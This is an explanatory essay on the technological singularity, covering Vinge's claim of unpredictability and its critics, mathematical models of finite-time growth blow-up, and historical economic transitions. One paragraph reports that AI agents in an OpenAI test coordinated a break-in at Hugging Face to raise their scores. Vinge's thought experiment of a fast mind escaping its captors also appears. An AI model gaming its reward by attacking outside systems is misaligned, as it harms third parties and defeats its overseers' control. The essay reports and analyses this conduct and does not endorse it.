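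Constraints rule out some futures but are not enough to predict which of the others will happen. Nielsen conceded that the limits he had described were arguably not so interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about how social, political and economic institutions would develop.

When the first superhuman mind arrives depends on the work of people and ordinary machines, so the argument against predicting what smarter minds will do does not rule out estimating that date. Vinge was therefore consistent when he gave a range of years for the singularity while doubting that anyone could see past it. Forecasts of the arrival date often fail for more ordinary reasons, as Good's did. The argument does apply to the timing of later events, which would depend partly on what the superhuman minds chose to do.

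### Bostrom's and Hanson's objections

In his 1998 comment, Bostrom identified three separate claims in Vinge's writing, which he called Verticality (extremely fast progress), Superintelligence and Unpredictability. He was not sure whether Vinge meant all three to define the singularity. If the first two came true and the third failed, Bostrom asked, would there have been no singularity, or one whose nature Vinge had misjudged?

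Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability a defining feature of the singularity, and said that this tended to create "a mental block". He called it "a very strong claim", because it means that people cannot get knowledge of the world after the singularity, not just that they lack it now. People who believed it would have no reason to try to steer the singularity towards a good result, since they could not anticipate the effects of their actions.

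Bostrom then predicted that a superintelligence would probably start a wave of space colonisation that spread outwards at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were many competing superintelligences, economic reasoning could help predict some of their behaviour. His most ambitious suggestion, which he called the track hypothesis, was that forecasters could predict the future from people's values. He reasoned that people will build the first superintelligences, or become them, and so can influence what they value. A superintelligence with advanced technology would then reshape the world to fit those values. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people are likely to hold at the time, work out the best possible world according to each, and expect the future to settle into one of these worlds.

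Like the chess forecast, this one works only if the forecaster knows the goal, which here is a chosen value instead of checkmate. Bostrom assumed that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. He also accepted that it might be hard to calculate what arrangement of matter would best satisfy a given value, or to imagine living in such a world.

The Hugging Face break-in suggests that knowing an AI's goal may not be enough to predict how it will pursue that goal. The break-in began in a test that OpenAI had set up, so the company knew what the test rewarded. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *Telling the Future*, hundreds of AI agents coordinated the attack to try to get better scores. OpenAI evidently did not expect this, even though the agents were not superintelligent.

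Hanson objected to Vinge's comparison of humans facing superhuman minds with goldfish facing humans. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds in general. They might need new concepts to understand the most capable future minds, but Hanson saw little reason to think nobody could explain those concepts to them. Groups of people also understand things that no single member does. Hanson expected vision to fade into "a fog of possibilities, as usual" rather than stop at Vinge's opaque wall.

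Hanson's reply is a better argument that people could still understand events than that they could predict them. A chess commentator can explain a brilliant move to an average club player within minutes, but the player would not have found it beforehand. If superhuman minds acted first and explained themselves later, people might understand the past quite well but still be unable to plan for the next year.

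Hal Finney, who took part in the mailing-list discussion, argued that even insects predict humans in a limited way. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, so it has a workable model of the human behaviour that matters most to it. People might likewise foresee a few simple things about far more intelligent minds. But the butterfly's model does not cover insecticide, and a forecaster relying on a few simple regularities could miss equally serious dangers.

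### How far Vinge gave way

Vinge's critics mostly accepted the idea of superhuman minds but disputed whether such minds would be unknowable. He replied that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress and would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He considered this milder version of his position "still very credible".

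He did not entirely give up the strong version, which he still favoured intuitively. But he admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view more plausible. On that view, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one. This part would make decisions using the results of a vast amount of unconscious work, much as people rely on intuition. People might then understand what such a mind was trying to do, but not how it reached its conclusions.

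Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke fans who treated the word "unknowable" as a reason to stop thinking. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that such speculation would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition were slow.

This settled much of the dispute. On 7 September Hanson wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the new wording. He moved on to how fast change would come. Nine days later Vinge wrote that his two points left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". Hanson gave up on a focused discussion, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans."

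This is a little unfair, because the milder claim, that superhuman minds will make forecasts worse, can be tested. But Hanson was right that it is much weaker than the claim that an opaque wall blocks our view of the future.

### Vinge's own guesses about the world afterwards

Vinge himself made predictions in the 1993 essay about both weak superhumanity (a sped-up human mind) and strong superhumanity. To show that people could not safely confine even the weak kind, he asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would have a year to think for every 32 seconds that passed for the captors. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner could find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time. He did not say how, so he again predicted an outcome but not the steps leading to it.

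Speed is the main obstacle to predicting a weakly superhuman mind. Such a mind thinks in a human way, only faster, so a patient observer could in principle work through its reasoning, but not before it had acted. Vinge wrote in his message of 16 September 1998 that speeding up uploads, human minds copied into computers, would give only weak superhumanity, and that even immortal uploads would stay within the limits of "the original blueprint". Psychology and history would therefore still help somewhat in forecasting what uploads wanted.

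Strong superhumanity is harder to predict because extra time might not help. Vinge still guessed that such minds could exchange information at widely varying rates, including far faster than speech or writing. Parts of one mind might be copied and merged with another, and a mind's self-awareness might grow or shrink to fit the problem. He thought that some notions of ethics would still apply and that human extinction was possible. He also expected work to remain for minds of roughly human ability, perhaps as components of larger ones.

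These guesses contradict the claim that nothing about the world after the singularity is knowable. They are compatible with the milder claim because they mostly describe what strong superhumans could do, rather than what they would choose to do. Vinge also admitted in 1998 that his conjectures and scenarios were not consistent with one another, which he considered natural for scenarios. Incompatible scenarios can help people prepare, but they are not a forecast until someone says how likely each one is. The guesses therefore narrow his claim more than they weaken it, leaving a claim about particular choices and events that the chess example supports.

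### Is the limit like an event horizon?

The event horizon of a black hole blocks observation but not prediction, so it is an imperfect analogy for the limit of prediction, though many people use it. Outsiders cannot see a traveller who has crossed the horizon, but they can still use general relativity to predict how that traveller falls towards the centre. People living through a technological singularity would be able to observe much of what happened around them but would struggle to predict what came next.

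A limit on forecasting also differs from a black hole's horizon because it depends on the observer. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 debate, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" for this reason. He said the term implies an observer, many possible points of entry, and a position that always stays out of reach. He thought modern civilisation had already become unpredictable for most people.

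Vinge himself made a looser comparison, writing in his 1998 reply that a more complicated description becomes necessary where a smooth, simple model fails. On this account, the old forecasting methods stop working, but better ones may exist.

Bostrom's 2026 remark uses the horizon in yet another way. In The Week's account, his traveller notices nothing but is cut off from the rest of the universe forever. Bostrom is right that the traveller would notice nothing if the black hole is large enough. Near a small one, gravity would pull so much harder on the nearer end of the traveller's body than on the farther end that the traveller would die before reaching the horizon.

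The remark is about being unable to turn back. If everything seems the same after the crossing, the traveller's everyday expectations are still coming true, so prediction has not yet failed. The traveller also cannot detect the horizon by any measurement made on the spot, whereas forecasters who passed a prediction horizon could compare their forecasts with events and see that their accuracy had fallen.

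Altman used the same image in 2025, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Fortune, 2025). He immediately added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, which is itself a forecast. Fortune took his horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which may be an important threshold but is not a point beyond which prediction fails.

### Unpredictability without greater minds

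Vinge's conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, treat unpredictability as a matter of degree. Nielsen had suggested a more precise standard, by which an event is at least partly predictable if forecasters have good reason to give different probabilities to different results. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified a very high probability. By this standard, the prediction horizon would vary by question. Forecasts about new inventions might become useless within a year, while forecasts on questions that physical limits largely settle might stay useful for decades.

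Fast change can shorten these periods without any superhuman mind. Suppose forecasters can foresee the effects of only the next three doublings in a technology's power. If the time per doubling falls from two years to four months, they can see one year ahead instead of six, even if human researchers make every discovery. Complexity can have a similar effect, even in systems that no mind directs. Weather forecasts, for example, lose most of their detail after about two weeks.

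In a 1998 discussion with Vinge, Bostrom imagined a world where people had developed nanotechnology that could build almost anything atom by atom, but not superintelligence. He expected progress there to be very fast by the standards of the time, but did not think it would be a singularity, because designing complex machines would still take years. Vinge agreed, and expected tools and design problems to become so complex that overall progress would level off. Neither claimed that such a world would be easy to forecast, and its inhabitants might repeatedly be wrong about the next decade.

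If a purely human boom slowed down, forecasters would have time to study it and their predictions should improve, whereas a strongly superhuman mind could keep surprising them at any pace. While change is fast, however, both produce the same record of failed forecasts, so the failures alone cannot show that a singularity in Vinge's sense has happened.

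## When does growth head for infinity, and when does it only look that way?

A forecast can also break down for a purely mathematical reason. Some of the equations researchers use for self-improving technology reach infinity on a definite date and give no sensible value after it. Sandberg listed this sense of "singularity" as infinite progress, and it is the closest to the word's mathematical meaning. Small details of an equation determine whether it has such a date, and two curves can look almost the same for years even though only one has such a date.

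### The growth exponent

Most of these models build on one equation. Let A be the thing that grows, for example the efficiency of AI software. Then:

rate of change of A = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The power p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, k × A^(p − 1). As A rises, this rate falls if p is below 1, stays constant if p is 1, and rises if p is above 1.

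Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, so growth begins at 10% a year whatever the value of p.

| Growth exponent | Type of growth | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | Linear | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2 |
| p = 1/2 | Quadratic | 1.56 | 2.10 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| p = 1 | Exponential | 1.65 | 2.46 | 2.69 | 2.72 |
| p = 2 | Hyperbolic | 2 | 10 | 100 | Infinite |

Doubling times explain the last row. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years, so infinitely many doublings take forever. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. These times add up to 10 years, so infinitely many doublings happen before year 10.

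Any exponent above 1 has the same effect, but the date moves further into the future as p falls towards 1. When A starts at 1, it reaches infinity after 1/(k × (p − 1)) years, which is 100 years for p = 1.1 and 1,000 years for p = 1.01. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked through this case and wrote that he had been surprised when merely changing the exponent from 1 to 2 produced a singularity. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, showed that if capability grows at least as fast as the equation with p above 1, it becomes infinite no later than the date the formula gives. If p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, it never becomes infinite.

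When p is close to 1, tiny differences in the exponent therefore determine the long-run result but barely change the short-run one. In the example above, A after ten years is 2.72 with p = 1 and 2.73 with p = 1.01. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell those apart.

The exponent p usually comes from a model of research. Ord starts from one by the economist Charles Jones, in which the output of new ideas depends on the number of researchers and on the existing ideas, A. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate and obstruct one another's work, so the number of researchers is raised to a power λ that is at most 1. They also tend to find the easier ideas first, which lowers the power on A by β. With a fixed number of human researchers, p is 1 − β, which is below 1, so technology grows more slowly than exponentially.

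Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that A measures how efficiently their software uses computers. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run, which adds λ to the exponent and gives p = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 1.2 and the model reaches infinity. If the values are swapped, p is 0.8 and it does not. Which case applies is an empirical question about returns to research. Ord points out that this is a model of a labour explosion, in which the number of AI researchers soars but none of them has to become more intelligent.

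*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, calls explosive growth Type I if growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date, and Type II if output becomes infinite in finite time. In their model, machines that do all the work of producing goods lead to Type I growth as long as technology keeps improving. Machines that do all the research lead to Type II growth if existing ideas make new ones easier to find. Type II growth can occur even when machines do only part of both kinds of work, if tasks can substitute for one another well enough. Jones later marked a step in the published proof of this result as wrong and credited Philip Trammell with a correct one. *Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, uses the same labels in its list of AI's possible effects, which also includes a permanently higher growth rate and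 a lower one.

Aghion and colleagues think Vinge appears to predict a Type II event and Kurzweil a Type I event. They are right about Kurzweil, who rejected infinite knowledge, but Vinge's singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite.

### Faster than every exponential, but never infinite

The equation with A^p cannot produce Type I growth. Whenever p exceeds 1, the growth rate rises without limit and A also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's 2026 paper shows that this results from using a simple power of A, and that other equations behave differently.

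Ord replaces k × A^p with an unspecified function f(A), so the rate of change can depend on A in any way. Growth eventually becomes faster than every exponential if the percentage growth rate, f(A) divided by A, rises without limit. When A grows by f(A) a year, the time a small gain takes is its size divided by f(A), so the total time from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, A has a finite-time singularity. The function must also stay above zero, since otherwise growth stops before A reaches infinity.

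For f(A) = 0.1 × A², the integral from 1 to infinity is 10, which matches the table. For f(A) = A × log A, the integral diverges, so A always stays finite, even though log A rises without limit and A grows faster than any exponential.

Moravec's notes contain a slightly different version, A × (1 + log A). The added 1 lets growth start from A = 1, where log A is zero. With k = 0.1, A is about 5.6 after ten years, 595 after twenty and 190 million after thirty. After fifty years it has 65 digits. Like Kurzweil's curve, this is a double exponential, so A has a finite value in every year.

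If the bracket is squared, giving 0.1 × A × (1 + log A)², A again becomes infinite in finite time. This happens at year 10, as in the p = 2 example, but at year 9 A is already about 8,100, compared with 10 when p = 2. Ord describes this type of growth as faster than any hyperbola but less explosive, because less of the rise happens in the final moment.

A small change in the growth equation can determine whether A stays finite. If A increases at the rate A × log A × log(log A), it grows as a triple exponential, which is finite at every date. Multiplying the rate by further nested logarithms makes growth faster but still finite. But raising the last factor to any power above 1 produces a singularity, with A becoming infinite at a finite date.

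Ord first treats growth of this kind as a narrow possibility, then gives one way it could arise. Suppose there are A AI researchers and each benefits a little from the others' work, in proportion to log A. Total progress is then proportional to A × log A. Kurzweil had used similar reasoning about networks. Ord accepts that duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could quickly push growth out of this range.

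His result means that a rising growth rate in data is not enough to show that a singularity is coming. Suppose that an AI measure grows at a rate of 10% a month, then 20%, then 30%. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and is finite at every date. Someone who assumed the simple power equation might conclude from the same figures that the measure was heading for infinity.

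Jafari and colleagues propose testing for runaway growth by estimating the exponent p from records of capability. On a log-log graph of the rate of improvement against capability, p is the slope. A slope above 1 is some evidence for explosive growth, as Ord agrees, but whether growth blows up depends on its whole course, including the part no one has measured. The slope could fall later, or rise after a long period below 1.

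The slope also depends on the scale's zero point. If A grows exponentially from 1, the slope is 1. Adding 100 to every score changes nothing about the AI systems, but it raises the slope at the start to 101. Jafari and colleagues fix a standard scale for capability, which makes results comparable, but its zero point is still a convention.

### Why the length of each round matters

All the equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so any gain in A immediately speeds up further gains. Real feedback loops have a delay, because a person or an AI system has to design, build and test each improved version before it can contribute to the next one.

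The delay keeps growth from reaching infinity in finite time. Under the rule "rate = A²", with A starting at 1, continuous growth makes A infinite at time 1. If the rule is applied in yearly steps instead, A grows each year by the square of its value at the start of that year. Its values are then 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and the next is over three million. A is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of steps come before that date and each adds a finite amount.

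The difference comes from how often gains compound. At the end of the first year, A is 2 with one yearly step, 2.6 with two half-yearly steps, and 6.1 with ten steps. More frequent steps raise the figure without limit, and the continuous equation is the extreme case in which gains compound infinitely often within the year.

Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, a term he takes from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If it has any minimum, even a second, A cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each round adds. The generation time must also fall fast enough for the total time to be finite. If successive rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total grows without limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is 2 years.

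He sums this up in a theorem about growth in separate rounds. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

- Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains from those rounds add up without bound.

A singularity requires both that A grow without limit and that all the rounds of growth fit into a finite time. Ord gives an example in which each round multiplies A by 2^A, while the rounds shorten as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A grows very fast, but there is no singularity because the rounds take infinitely long in total. In a second example, the nth round adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 years. The shrinking gains still add up without limit, and all the rounds fit into just over 100 years, so A becomes infinite in that time.

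Doubling time depends on both generation time, which is how long each round of growth takes, and how much each round adds. In the yearly sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, the implied doubling time falls from a year to about eight months, then four, then two. It keeps falling towards zero even though every round takes a year. Shrinking doubling times are therefore a sign of super-exponential growth, but not of a singularity.

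The loops in AI research vary widely in length. Ord says people or AI systems might redesign a model's scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, could take decades. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because a better scaffold can improve the same model only so much. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so he now considers super-exponential growth without a singularity the default among explosive outcomes. He also suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

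A large company's progress may be smoother than a staircase because it runs many overlapping projects, but the delay remains. Ord notes that a continuous equation in which today's growth depends on the value of A some fixed time ago also cannot reach infinity.

His result limits what can happen in theory more than what people might experience. In the yearly example, A has 209 digits after ten years. A real quantity is unlikely to follow such a curve for long, and whatever stopped it would probably also stop a curve that goes to infinity.

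### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) described an early model in which AI makes each round of its own improvement shorter than the last. At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. He assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years, and the same money would buy still more artificial scientists.

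How soon Solomonoff's equations reach infinity depends on annual spending. If a year's spending at starting prices buys machines equal to the whole human community, they reach it in 4.62 years. With a tenth of that money it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 therefore makes the wait less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

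In Ord's simple version, AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years. The AI researchers run on these computers, so they now work twice as fast and finish the next doubling in 1 year. The one after that takes half a year, then a quarter. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, at which point computer speed would be infinite. This example satisfies both parts of Ord's theorem, so working in separate rounds does not remove the singularity.

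The assumption that the whole round speeds up along with the researchers' thinking fails in practice. In this series the tenth doubling would take about 34 hours and the twentieth two minutes. For each doubling, someone would have to design a new generation of chips, manufacture it and move the AI researchers onto it within that time. Faster thinking shortens the design work, but factories need time to make chips and install new equipment. Ord adds that each doubling of chip performance has so far needed more labour and more capital than the last, and that physical limits would eventually end the series.

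Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. The series is unchanged for the first five doublings, which take 3.9 years and make computers 32 times faster. After that, speed doubles once a month, which is ordinary exponential growth. At the end of year five, computers would be about 260,000 times faster than at the start, and their speed would never become infinite.

Solomonoff saw a different weak point in his model, its critical assumption that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. That fall had so far relied on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He could see several more on the way, but for any beyond those, he wrote, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

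Moravec tried to separate the human contribution from that of the machines in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), four years before the equations described above. He assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. If people working at a steady pace produce all the knowledge, computer speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers also produce knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, their speed reaches infinity at a finite date.

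For most of its course, the combined model is hard to tell apart from Moore's law. If human effort alone doubles computer speed every two years, it multiplies speed by 2.72 about every 2.9 years. In the combined model, speed rises by factors of 2.75, 2.81, 2.99 and 3.72 over the first four of the last five such periods before the singularity, and becomes infinite in the fifth. An observer with noisy data might notice little difference until the last few years.

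Moravec called his own assumption about knowledge "surely too optimistic". New discoveries often make older ones obsolete instead of multiplying their effect, and searching through more knowledge may take more computing. He then tried a weaker assumption, that computer speed is merely proportional to knowledge, which gives exponential growth. But if the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows with the square of knowledge, and the model again reaches a singularity. These models suggest that an infinity is easy to produce on paper, but they do not show that one is likely, because both versions leave out any minimum time per round.

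### Infinities that come from the measuring scale

Even a real process that satisfied every condition might reach infinity on only one scale. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of the tasks in a fixed set, and that share rises by one percentage point a month. The ratio of successes to failures grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. On the percentage scale, the system reaches 100% after ten months, which is impressive but not paradoxical.

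Engineers often use another measure, the mean time between failures. It starts at 10 tasks, because the system fails once in every ten. It reaches 20 after five months, 100 after nine months, and 1,000 after 9.9 months. At ten months it is infinite, because the system no longer fails. These are the values of A in the p = 2 example, multiplied by ten. The same progress is a straight line by the first measure and a hyperbola with a singularity by this one.

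Ord compares this with the history of black holes. Karl Schwarzschild published the first mathematical description of one in 1916, and it contained a singularity at the event horizon. Physicists later established that this singularity came from his choice of coordinates, so they call it a coordinate singularity. No change of coordinates removes the singularity at the centre, which Ord calls an essential singularity. His use of the term differs from the one in complex analysis, which Ulam may have had in mind.

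The distinction matters for METR's widely used time horizon, which is the length of the longest tasks that AI agents complete half the time. If an agent makes fatal mistakes at random and at a constant rate, its time horizon is about 0.69 times its mean time between failures, so both would go to infinity together. Real agents are more complicated, but Ord thinks the two measures are still linked in this way. An agent with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of any length, within the routine professional computer work that METR tests. It could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might solve harder problems with much less computing.

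METR could not observe an infinite time horizon, since its tasks only go up to 16 hours. But a curve that keeps getting steeper could come from an agent making its last few kinds of mistake less often. Ord also doubts that longer time horizons would by themselves cause a singularity, because they measure the length of tasks, while his theorem requires the rounds of AI research to become faster.

Changing the scale can make exponential growth linear, but it doesn't always remove an infinity. Elo ratings in chess, for example, are a logarithm of playing strength. If a program gains 40 points a year, its Elo rating grows linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 26% a year. But if its playing strength became infinite, its Elo rating would become infinite on the same date, because when a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. The infinity disappears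 only on a scale that stays finite as playing strength goes to infinity, such as the percentage of games won.

A narrow measure can also grow rapidly without a broad one keeping pace. AI software could become vastly more efficient without becoming good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and Ord suggests that performance may level off on other tasks. Aghion and colleagues make a similar argument about the economy. If a superintelligence raised productivity to infinity in some essential tasks but not others, total output would stay finite because the remaining tasks would limit it.

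### What modellers mean by an infinity

Researchers whose models reach infinity at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity, generally expect the models to stop applying before then. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually "indicate a breakdown of the validity of the equations". He thought infinity was "a bit high" as a forecast, and for his middle case he predicted growth by a factor of at least 100 over the 11 years before the singularity date.

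Sandberg compares growth models with singularities to Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which also contain mathematical singularities but are still extremely useful because they work well everywhere else. He thinks people should judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present, and treat its singularity as a sign that some neglected factor will become important before then.

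Some economists have instead ruled out any equation that leads to infinite knowledge. One paper that Sandberg discusses also requires that knowledge was never zero in the past. In the simple power equation, an exponent above 1 leads to infinite knowledge and an exponent below 1 implies zero knowledge at some past date, so only an exponent of exactly 1, which gives exponential growth, meets both requirements. Sandberg objects that this assumes the equation holds for all time, which is a strong assumption for a highly simplified model. A hyperbola could describe growth accurately for several decades and then stop fitting the data.

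This defence is reasonable, but it makes the model's date less informative. In the p = 2 example, A passes 1,000 less than four days before the end of year 10 and one million about five minutes before. If each round of improvement takes even a week, the equation is no longer accurate by then. The date is useful as a deadline by which growth must have changed form, but the equation doesn't show when the change will come or what will follow.

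Growth can be fast without heading for infinity. Ord gives the example of AI that makes research ten times faster but never speeds it up further. The growth curve would keep its old shape, but people would have to cope with a decade's worth of progress every year.

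## How does a singularity differ from an industrial or post-industrial transformation?

The Industrial Revolution is the best-known case of growth that sped up enormously and then settled at a new rate. Over several thousand years of farming, world output doubled about once every 900 years (less than 0.1% growth a year). By the later twentieth century, it was doubling about every 15 years (nearly 5% a year). Hanson gives both doubling times in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article that draws on estimates by economic historians.

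The industrial transformation took most of two centuries. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted growth curves to 54 estimates of world output since two million BC. In his simplest model, the largest part of the economy grows by about 0.08% a year until around 1730, by 1.2% until around 1903, and by 4.7% after that.

Industrialization changed most parts of life in the industrial countries. Most workers left farming, most families came to live in towns, and incomes rose to many times their old level. Yet the growth rate did not keep rising. Hanson found that world output grew fairly steadily from 1950 to 2003, and that no single technology had much visible effect on the figures, although jet travel, computers and the internet all spread in those years.

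Forecasts did fail during the industrial transformation. In 1798, in the middle of it, Thomas Malthus predicted that population growth would keep most people poor. The pace of growth was easier to predict once it had settled. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the Yale economist Nordhaus quotes a 1930 essay in which John Maynard Keynes imagined people eight times better off a hundred years later. That requires growth of about 2.1% a year, close to the actual growth of income per person in the United States. Keynes also thought that people would by then have most of the goods they wanted and would struggle to fill their leisure. Nordhaus sees no sign of this.

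The Industrial Revolution therefore fits Ulam's sentence about a singularity but not Vinge's definition, because people with ordinary minds did all of it.

### Did growth really settle at a steady rate?

Some researchers read the same history as one long acceleration. In an analysis by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, the world economy has grown super-exponentially, doubling faster on average as it got bigger. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* estimates that each doubling of the world economy multiplied its yearly gain by between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of 1.5 to 1.75. With p at 1.5, an economy growing by 1% a year would reach infinity in 200 years.

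Curves of this kind have a poor record as forecasts. When AI Impacts fitted one to the years 1300 to 1950, it reached infinity in the late twentieth century. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola did so in 2004, and a 1960 article in *Science* gave Friday 13 November 2026 as the date when the human population would become infinite. Hanson's hyperbola also missed the data by 10% on average, compared with less than 2% for his sequence of steady modes. This comparison somewhat favours the modes, which have more adjustable parameters and would probably fit better in any case.

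Other economists think that even steady percentage growth overstates how fast productivity rises. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) argues that productivity rises by roughly the same amount each year, and that this yearly gain has increased only occasionally, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, it grows by 2% at first but by only 1% once it has doubled. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested this across countries and periods. The evidence favoured the additive model even when they initially treated it as unlikely, and professional forecasts also matched it. Their result concerns productivity, and total output can still grow faster because labour and capital grow too. But if they are right, the industrial economy is even further from runaway growth than a steady percentage rate implies.

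### Bell's post-industrial society

In *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973), the sociologist Daniel Bell described a later change that he expected to emerge over the following thirty to fifty years in the United States, Western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. Most people would work in services such as health care, education, research and government instead of making goods. Professional and technical workers would become the leading occupational group.

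Bell considered the new role of theoretical knowledge more fundamental than either of these shifts. Many nineteenth-century inventors were gifted tinkerers who knew little of the science behind their devices, but the modern chemical industry needed a theory of molecules before it could design its products. Bell thought most innovation would come to depend on theory in this way, and that governments would also base policy on it. They would try to assess new technologies in advance and would rely on formal methods such as simulation and game theory, which he called intellectual technology.

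He did not claim that any of this would make growth accelerate. He expected services to slow growth, because productivity rises more slowly in them than in factories. He also thought it possible to forecast lasting trends, and subtitled the book "A Venture in Social Forecasting", but he thought particular events depend on too many accidents to predict. He limited his forecast to the structure of the economy and of work, which he said would raise questions for politics and culture but not determine the answers.

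The main trends have gone as he expected. Services now employ about four in five American workers. Meanwhile, growth has slowed. In a revision of his paper, Nordhaus (2017) shows American productivity growth rising from the late nineteenth century to a peak in the 1950s, then falling to a much lower rate after 1970. The economist William Baumol had explained how a move to services could contribute to such a slowdown. If productivity rises quickly in manufacturing and slowly in nursing, and people still want both, a growing share of spending goes to nursing and the average growth rate falls. Nordhaus estimates that shifts of this kind have reduced consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, so most of the slowdown must have other causes.

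A post-industrial society can change what most people do for a living and where its inventions come from while growth stays steady or slows. Even a very rich one would have only what Vinge called a "glut of technical riches", which is not a singularity.

### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson's model allows for a much larger break. Each of his growth modes has its own steady rate, and his formula lets the shift from one to the next be sudden or gradual. The version he prefers gives these figures, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison:

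| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

In this version, the transition to the industrial mode is still incomplete, which is how Hanson explains the gap between the mode's 6.3-year doubling time and the 15 years he saw in the data. So far, the world economy has not moved towards the faster rate. By Open Philanthropy's numbers, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

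Hanson estimates how fast the next mode would grow by assuming that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier modes outpaced their predecessors. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks, and dividing that by each of the three speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year, but it would still be finite and its growth exponential.

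He called this "a remarkably precise estimate", but the precision depends on his choice of model. His simpler version, which adds four exponential curves together, fits the data almost as well and allows a next doubling time of anywhere from about three weeks to four years. It also predicted twentieth-century growth better when both versions were fitted only to data up to 1900. It predicted a 35-fold rise in output, his preferred version predicted a 22-fold rise, and the actual rise was 37-fold.

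The timing is even less certain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the preferred version puts the next shift in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for as many doublings as the brain-growth mode did, the date is 2072. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, Hanson therefore claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Three earlier speed-ups, one of them involving the size of animal brains, are very little evidence for a fourth.

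### Why Hanson calls this a singularity

When Hanson announced a draft in March 2000, he titled his message *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* and wrote that the paper basically predicted a singularity in the next century. In the 2008 article, he defined a singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by very rapid and uneven change. By that standard, the shifts to farming and industry were also singularities. Each multiplied the growth rate by at least 60 and finished in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. Fire, writing and computers don't qualify because they left the growth rate of their era roughly unchanged.

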